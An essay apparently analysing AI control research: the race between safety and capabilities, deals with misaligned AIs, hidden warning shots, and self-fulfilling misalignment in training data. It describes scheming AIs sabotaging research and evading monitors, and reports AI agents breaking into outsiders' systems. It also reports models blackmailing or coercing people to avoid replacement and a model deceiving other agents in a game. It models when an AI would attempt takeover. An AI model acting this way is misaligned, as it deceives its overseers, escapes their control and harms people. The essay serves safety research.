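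Some alignment research resembles ordinary science, because experiments or mathematical proofs can show whether it is right. Other questions are more like philosophy, and people have little to go on except thinking about them. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part first and using it to improve the methods for checking AIs' work on the rest, though a hurried company might choose a different order. The 2026 experiments support the idea that experimental research can be automated, but nobody has yet shown that this leads to better ways of checking the more philosophical work.

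The only overall estimate of the time needed is Redwood's 2024 illustration of 15 months at a thirtyfold speed-up. Fixing a well-measured failure in a small model now takes days, but Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI works on something for several days. An agent can run 96 half-hour experiments in a row in 48 hours, but only ten three-day experiments in a month. More copies of the agent can test more ideas at once, but they can't use the result of an experiment that hasn't finished, so an extra month may help this kind of research more than a larger workforce would.

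### Would capabilities gain just as much?

A developer that learns how to get good research out of AIs can use it to make safer AIs or more capable ones. One commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that control would therefore leave safety research as far behind as before. In symbols, suppose that the necessary safety work would take $R_s$ years at ordinary speed, that uncontrollable AI is $R_c$ years away, and that AI multiplies the speed of the two kinds of research by $a_s$ and $a_c$. Safety finishes first only if

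$$\frac{a_s}{a_c}>\frac{R_s}{R_c}$$

Suppose safety research needs 30 years and capabilities research needs ten. If both speed up thirtyfold, safety takes 12 months and capabilities take four, so safety still finishes too late. To finish at the same time, safety research would have to speed up three times as much as capabilities research.

Capabilities may gain more than alignment. Researchers can usually tell from a benchmark whether an AI has become more capable, so agents get quick and reliable feedback. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly for this reason. AISI warns in its *Technical primer* (November 2026) that faster development could outpace the work of assessing risks and testing safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would keep AI progress from accelerating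 further.

Shlegeris replied that this is a general argument against anything that gives AI developers more options during a period of very rapid progress, though that doesn't make it wrong. He thinks making AI safer for a given amount of usefulness is usually a good bet. The commenter answered that the argument does count against most safety plans, namely those that don't include a pause. Shlegeris said that control was never meant to be a complete plan.

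Greenblatt answered that methods for getting honest work out of schemers speed up capability research only to the extent that schemers would have sabotaged it. Suppose AIs could speed up both safety and capability research thirtyfold, but would secretly limit the speedup of safety research to tenfold because poor safety research is harder to notice. Control would then triple the speed of safety research without speeding up capability research. In the example above, the safety work would take one year instead of three, but uncontrollable AI would still arrive after four months.

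The objection therefore succeeds against a plan of only control and faster research. A developer could change the ratio by giving most of its AI labour and computing power to safety, but that is a form of capability restraint, and a rival may not do the same. Redwood has recommended both control and restraint, since it wants companies to hold off on building wildly superintelligent AI while weaker AIs are enough for the most important problems. The objection is weaker against uses of the time that don't depend on winning a research race.

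### Evidence that changes minds

Catching an AI in a serious attempt at sabotage would give other companies and governments concrete evidence to act on. One commenter thought Wentworth's essay gave too little weight to the chance that convincing evidence of the danger would change what people do. Few people believe that racing to superintelligence is very dangerous, and the rest would act more cautiously if they did. AIs that people can still control could help produce the evidence, for example by running experiments on models that researchers deliberately misaligned.

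Habryka expected less from clear evidence of scheming. In the dialogue with Greenblatt, he said it could help slow AI development, but that it would be hard to make airtight and that commercial pressure would remain strong. Researchers had already built AIs that appeared to scheme, without much effect on policy. Greenblatt also doubted that catching one scheming AI would teach researchers how to prevent scheming. He thought it more likely that the discovery would prompt a serious response from society, and that better science would follow.

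In 2026, AIs broke into other organisations' systems. How companies responded is a partial test of whether evidence of danger would make them slow down, although these AIs were not known to be schemers. Some people inside the companies are now persuaded of the danger. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Yet METR found in the autumn that development at Anthropic was speeding up. Proof of scheming would be stronger evidence than these incidents, but companies would still have the same reasons to keep going.

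No source estimates how long this use would take. The important quantity is the time left in the window after the AI is caught. In a year-long window, catching it in the first month leaves 11 months to respond, while catching it in the last month leaves almost none. Better detection early in the window could therefore be worth more than a longer window.

### Deals with AIs that cannot take over

People could also offer a misaligned AI something it wants in return for honest work, or for admitting that it is misaligned. Whether it accepts depends on what it expects from the alternative. Let $V$ be the value the AI places on a successful takeover, $c$ the value of cooperating without a deal, $d$ the value of cooperating with one, and $q$ its confidence that people will pay. If a failed takeover is worth nothing to it, it prefers to cooperate as long as its chance of success is below

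$$p^*=\frac{q\,d+(1-q)\,c}{V}$$

Suppose a takeover is worth 100 to the AI and ordinary cooperation is worth 5. Without a deal, it would rebel if its chance of success were above 5%. If people promise it 50 for cooperating and it believes them with 30% confidence, that threshold rises to 18.5%. If safeguards then limit its chance of success to 15%, it does better by cooperating, though neither the safeguards nor the promise would have been enough alone. At a 90% chance of success, it would rebel even if it fully believed the promise, so people have to make such deals while control still works.

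In his essay on controlling AIs' options, Carlsmith discusses what else a deal requires. People may not know what the AI wants, but they could offer something useful for almost any purpose, such as money or computing power, or promise to use better tools later to find out what it wants. They should pay only for cooperation they can verify, now or later, so that they don't reward the AI for pretending to cooperate. Setting the price is harder. An AI with modest or short-term wants might settle for little. If the value it gets grows in proportion to what it controls, a payment worth 50 in the example would be half of everything it could gain by taking over.

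Greenblatt and Habryka disagreed about whether an AI would believe the offer. Habryka doubted that people could make contracts that would bind them in the future, and thought they had a weak bargaining position if they were likely to lose control anyway. Greenblatt thought people could plausibly make an AI more than 30% confident that it would be paid. He also argued that the bargaining position depends partly on the deal itself, because people are more likely to stay in control if the AIs work honestly. He also wants deals for a moral reason, because he thinks it is wrong simply to use AIs that strongly object to the work.

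A company could make an offer quickly and pay years after the window has closed. More time would mainly help people build a record of keeping small promises. Carlsmith is more optimistic about making short-term rewards credible than long-term ones.

### Stronger defences and time for governments

Today's AIs are best suited to improving the world's defences, because they are already good at finding flaws in software. Greenblatt's list of less decisive uses for controlled AIs includes massively improving security and building tools that would make control cheap and easy for other developers. This work can also lengthen the window, because AIs at careless companies would need to be more capable to take over.

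People can test a repair more easily than a theory of alignment, but they still have to make sure that the AI has reported every flaw it found. Installing the repairs may also take longer than finding the flaws, because the owners of power stations, hospitals and banks have to do it, and they will often want to check that nothing else stops working. So it makes sense to start finding and repairing flaws before AIs are dangerous.

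Governments need time too, and AI speeds up their work much less than it speeds up research. AIs could help officials draft a law or check compliance with a treaty, but people would still have to agree to the law or treaty. If AI sped up research thirtyfold, a six-month window might allow 15 years' worth of research but little more than six months' worth of legislative work. That might still be too short to negotiate a treaty from scratch.

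Governments also lack basic information about where AI development stands. Pistillo and colleagues note that companies disclose only voluntarily and sporadically how much of their research they have delegated to AI, and that each company uses its own measures. They want a US government centre for AI standards to set up a task force that would quickly write a minimum reporting standard, focused on how far AIs have taken over review and decisions. Such reports would help a government prepare emergency plans and judge when to use them.

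The most ambitious option on Greenblatt's list that involves governments is to partner with them to prevent anyone from building more powerful AI for a long time. He sometimes sums it up as "human-ish-level AI and bombs go a long way". The leading developers would first collect most of the benefits people want from AI, including a great deal of money, so they would give up less by stopping. Habryka worried that the people with the earliest access to these AIs would have strong reasons to oppose a slowdown and could use the AIs to defeat one. Controlled AIs would make a moratorium easier to enforce, but the companies that own them would have to want one, or a government would have to be able to force them to accept it.

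## Could control research make things worse?

Control research is wasted if nobody uses the extra time or installs the safeguards, but some critics think it could also do real damage. It might hide the danger, encourage developers to take more risks, teach AIs to see people as enemies, or make it easier to exploit AIs that object to the work. If a developer could prevent one of these harms by also working on alignment, reporting what it catches and being prepared to stop, then the objection is to relying on control alone, not to doing the research at all.

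### Disasters too small to end the world

Kulveit (2025), in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, argues that control may prevent the accidents that would otherwise frighten people into acting, though he presents this as a guess. He thinks control makes little difference if alignment is going well. If it is going badly, a misaligned AI that escapes its company would still have to overcome the rest of society, which is hard. In most cases where control would stop such an AI, he expects that society would have stopped it anyway, after some damage that would have served as a warning. With control, he expects people to see only incidents too small to change anything, until an AI can defeat both the safeguards and society's other defenses.

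Kulveit cites aviation as a precedent, where governments acted only after people had died, even when the faults were already known. He also mentions Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that alarmed users in 2023 and that people campaigned to free. He guesses that proper control measures would have prevented the whole episode.

Ryan Greenblatt takes the worry seriously but doubts that it makes control harmful on balance. He would be surprised if the best way to get evidence of misbehaviour were to avoid looking for it. A lost warning matters only if control prevented the incident, the incident would have provoked a strong response, and it carried little risk of ending in takeover. The clearest case would be a weak AI that escapes with less than a 1% chance of succeeding, yet does enough obvious damage to cause alarm. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that wants power usually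 does better by staying quiet. It could run unmonitored copies of itself inside the company, sabotage research or manipulate people. Outsiders would see none of this, so only the company could catch it.

Kulveit answered that seeking power secretly is much harder than seeking it openly, and that even quite clever AIs would make mistakes. He expects incidents of every size and would rather they came from less capable AIs. Greenblatt expects no public accidents until it is too late, and especially no deadly ones, perhaps partly because he expects faster progress. The break-ins of 2026 favour Kulveit's view, since AI agents damaged outsiders' security well before anyone thought they could take over. But nobody has shown that those agents were scheming, so they may have had no reason to hide.

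One commenter thought it "naïvely evil" to knowingly let the world suffer a medium-sized catastrophe. Kulveit replied that he was not asking anyone to create disasters. The commenter answered that Kulveit was still asking people not to prevent them, because of a guess about how others would behave. Kulveit was also asked whether his reasoning implied that companies should publish the weights of AIs that can automate whole fields of research. That would certainly produce visible havoc, but would also make slowing down nearly impossible.

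Better-behaved models also cause fewer accidents, so Kulveit's argument could apply equally to alignment research. He thinks that depends on the kind of research, because some kinds carry over to stronger AIs better than others. He exempts containment based on formal methods for much the same reason. So he objects to safeguards that work for a while and then fail.

### Who has to find out?

Greenblatt wrote that "we" would catch the AI, meaning the company. Kulveit expects a company that catches its AI to announce only that its safety systems worked as designed, because the full story could destroy the company. He also doubts that any leading company would shut down over what it found. A company that withholds the full story gives up most of the benefits of catching the AI.

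Some invented numbers show how much depends on this:

| Situation | Someone notices the attempt | Outsiders learn of it | They respond strongly | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, secretive company | 80% | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| Control, company must report | 80% | 100% | 20% | 16% |
| No control, stealthy AI | 10% | 100% | 60% | 6% |
| No control, clumsy AI | 50% | 100% | 60% | 30% |

The table assumes that people respond three times as readily to real damage as to an attempt that was stopped. If AIs are stealthy, as Greenblatt expects, control at a secretive company produces fewer useful warnings than no control. If the company has a duty to report, control produces more, and by a wider margin. If AIs are clumsy, as Kulveit expects, having no control produces the most warnings, but people then have to survive every attempt that nobody stopped.

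It therefore matters a great deal who learns of a caught attempt, though the whole public doesn't have to be told. A government that received a confidential report could restrict the model and warn other companies. Anthropic published fairly detailed accounts of its own models' break-ins in 2026, which is better than Kulveit predicted. But those break-ins had victims outside the company who might have spoken up anyway, which wouldn't be true of sabotage caught inside a company.

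Losing a warning can also shorten the window. In the earlier example, further research lengthens the window from five months to six, and halving the speed of development doubles its length in either case. Suppose that a visible accident at the start of the window would have had a 50% chance of causing that slowdown. Without the research, the window would then last seven and a half months on average. The research raises that average only if the chance of a slowdown stays above 25%. It would still lengthen the window if it concealed only a few warnings, but concealing all of them would shorten the window by a month and a half.

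If an accident would not have made anyone slow down, preventing it does not remove a chance to slow down. Another commenter expects society to respond only to mass job losses, and expects the outcome to be settled by then. Kulveit's objection is therefore strongest if society reacts to accidents but not to reports. If reports are enough to make society react, the objection is mostly to relying on control without a duty to disclose.

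### A dam that is too small

Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back the smaller, more frequent floods but not the 50-year flood. People feel safe, build houses close to the river and lose more when the big flood comes. An AI company that trusts its safeguards might likewise give its models more permissions or build the next one sooner. In this argument, the harm comes from a change in what the company is willing to do. A separate objection is that control speeds up capabilities research as much as safety research.

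The commenter who had called Kulveit's position naïve pointed out that several houses already stand by the river. How much that helps the case for control research depends on what a company would do without new safeguards. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of scheming, and a scheming AI would defeat ordinary precautions half the time. With only those precautions, the risk of catastrophe is 5%. Tests suggest that new safeguards cut a schemer's chance of success below 1%, but the true figure is 10%, which is within the range Redwood Research guesses for such a test result. With the new safeguards, the risk of catastrophe is 1%.

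If safeguards cut the risk of running an AI from 5% to 1%, they help when the company would have run it anyway, but they add a 1% risk when the company would otherwise have left it switched off. They reduce the expected risk overall if there is more than a 20% chance that the company would have run the AI without them. That chance looks much higher than 20% today, since companies already run AIs whose loyalty they can't establish.

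The risk from AI might be lower if AIs became so untrustworthy that they were bad at their jobs. An AI that spoils half of its employer's research is a poor investment, so a company might hesitate to build a more capable one. Methods for getting honest work out of scheming AIs would remove that commercial reason to hesitate.

Safeguards already replace caution in small ways. For example, Anthropic's automatic approval of its programming agent's actions makes the agent safer only if the approving model catches more than users did. In the discussion of Kulveit's post, a commenter noticed that OpenAI's safety principles, read literally, would let the company keep using a model it knew to be misaligned, in a restricted setting or with trusted users, though most readers would take the passage to be about misuse.

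Such risk-taking shortens the window, measured in months, even if the takeover threshold rises. In the same example, a company that felt safe enough to develop AI 20% faster would lose the entire extra month. A firm commitment to stop at a given test result would limit the damage, so this is mainly an objection to relying on control alone. But researchers can't prevent a company that relies on control alone from using the methods they publish, and better methods may make that company's plan look more respectable.

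### Teaching AIs to be enemies

Language models learn from text how AIs are expected to behave. Control researchers write about AIs that plot against their overseers, and companies test their models by staging opportunities to misbehave. Accounts of this work can end up in the training data of later models. Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, warned that a model trained on predictions that powerful AIs will have bad goals may be more likely to adopt them. Such text might also make the model better at getting around safeguards.

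The researcher who wants eight people on alignment for each one on control raised a version of this worry: that treating an AI with distrust turns it into an adversary. If true, this would be a reason to give up control altogether, but the researcher did not find it convincing enough for that. Defenders of control reply that an AI so easily swayed would also be too unreliable to be very useful, and that later training mostly determines how a model behaves. Developers can also tell their AIs honestly why they take precautions.

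Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such text directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four small models of 6.9 billion parameters each and varied only the material about AI. In two of them, about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents in which AIs behaved badly or well. The models then answered 4,174 questions about what an AI should do in a difficult situation, choosing between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would, for example, help the AI gain power or avoid shutdown.

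| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices on topics the invented documents covered | Misaligned choices on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The hostile documents had a small effect that did not spread to new topics. The friendly documents had a much larger effect, and worked better than removing discussion of AI. After all four models went through the same further training, the model trained on hostile documents chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. However, they trained each model only once, and choosing between two written answers is very different from taking an action.

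OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat this on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 of the hostile documents, one on as many friendly ones, and one on neither. One of the hostile documents describes an AI monitor that keeps silent about a flaw in another AI's code, the kind of situation control researchers write about. After OpenAI trained all three versions to reason, without any safety training, they still differed slightly on the original questions. On more realistic tests of chat and independent work, neither kind of document gave a consistent advantage, and the version trained on the hostile documents sometimes did better.

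The expectations a model picks up from stories can still affect its behavior where its safety training has gaps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this is largely why earlier Claude models blackmailed people in staged tests, where the models probably acted on expectations about AIs learned from science fiction. In one experiment, training a model on stories of AIs behaving well and documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on this kind of test. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on very similar scenarios, so their scores are weaker evidence of good character.

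AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* accepts that the effect is real but argues that it probably won't be a major cause of misbehaviour. It discusses an experiment on cheating in which even simple later training removed most of the tendency to cheat. It also notes that documents added by fine-tuning stand out far more to a model than the same documents would in its original training data.

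Training documents about people may affect models more than documents about AIs do. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on matched sets of documents about why people use chatbots. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. In a game where five AIs share a lake of fish, one such copy among four ordinary models ruined the fishery in all 15 runs, and each time it wrote private plans to mislead the others. When a copy trained on documents about helpful users took its place, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full 12 months. With a copy trained on the hostile-AI documents from Tice and colleagues' work, five of 15 groups survived, and that copy hardly ever wrote plans to deceive.

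These results do not show that control makes AIs hostile. Kumar and colleagues' documents describe people exploiting one another, whereas control involves people guarding against an AI. None of these experiments isolates the effect of reading about monitoring and red teams. But the results suggest that developers should pay attention to how training data portrays the people an AI works for.

A model's instructions can also express distrust of it. Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, gave four models a fictional company's email, which revealed an executive's affair and a plan to replace the AI. With neutral background text, Gemini 2.5 Pro used blackmail or other coercion in 41.5% of trials. The rate fell to 19% when the text described the AI as a trusted colleague. When the text said that colleagues doubted its reliability, the rate was 37.5%,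 not significantly different from the neutral result. The other three models rarely misbehaved in any condition. The friendly text also told the AI that nobody was testing it, so trust may not explain the whole effect. A company that monitors an AI can still treat it politely, but cannot honestly tell it that nobody is testing it.

If the effect on scheming is as small as these experiments suggest, the benefit of good safeguards far outweighs it. In Tice and colleagues' test, hostile text raised the rate of misaligned choices by about an eighth. Suppose that control raised a 10% chance of scheming by the same proportion, to about 11%, but made a schemer ten times less likely to succeed. The risk of catastrophe would still fall by almost nine tenths. If an AI is too capable to control, though, safeguards don't reduce the risk, so any added hostility only increases it. The effect therefore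 wouldn't shorten the window, but it could undo some of the window's benefit by making the AIs that come afterwards more dangerous. The most promising remedy is training on better examples, which a company can do while keeping its safeguards.

### Work from unwilling minds

AIs might have interests of their own, and some people think it could be wrong to make them work under guard. One critic compares this to slavery and would accept some of it if it saved the world, but not otherwise. A defender of control replied that the methods themselves are objectionable only if it is wrong to frustrate an AI's desire to take over.

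Greenblatt thinks developers should try to learn what AIs want and satisfy it where they can, for example by preserving a model's weights so that people can compensate it later. He thinks it would be pretty bad if AIs didn't want to work for any payment people would offer, but he doesn't think control makes this notably worse. Control lets people enforce an agreement, and it weakens the AI's bargaining position.

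An AI's weaker bargaining position under control matters because an AI that can neither leave nor resist may accept very poor terms. Its consent would be weak evidence that the deal was fair. *Consider granting AIs freedom* says that if an AI asked for the right to own property or make contracts, people would probably take the request as a sign of misaligned goals and call for tighter safety measures. A company that treats every complaint as a threat will have trouble learning what its AIs want.

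Greenblatt's answer also assumes that the unwilling AIs exist. If control makes them profitable, companies may create many more, so anyone who accepts the dam argument has a further reason to worry about this one. Control research itself requires little unwilling labour, since researchers can usually study an attack by asking or training a model to carry it out. The moral objection is mainly to how companies would use the results, and it applies whether or not those companies also work on alignment.

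The moral objection limits what people may do during the window, but it doesn't change the window's length, because it affects neither the takeover threshold nor the speed of development. If a company let its AIs refuse work and half of them did, it would get about half as much research from them in the same time. It could recover some of the lost research by offering the AIs better terms.
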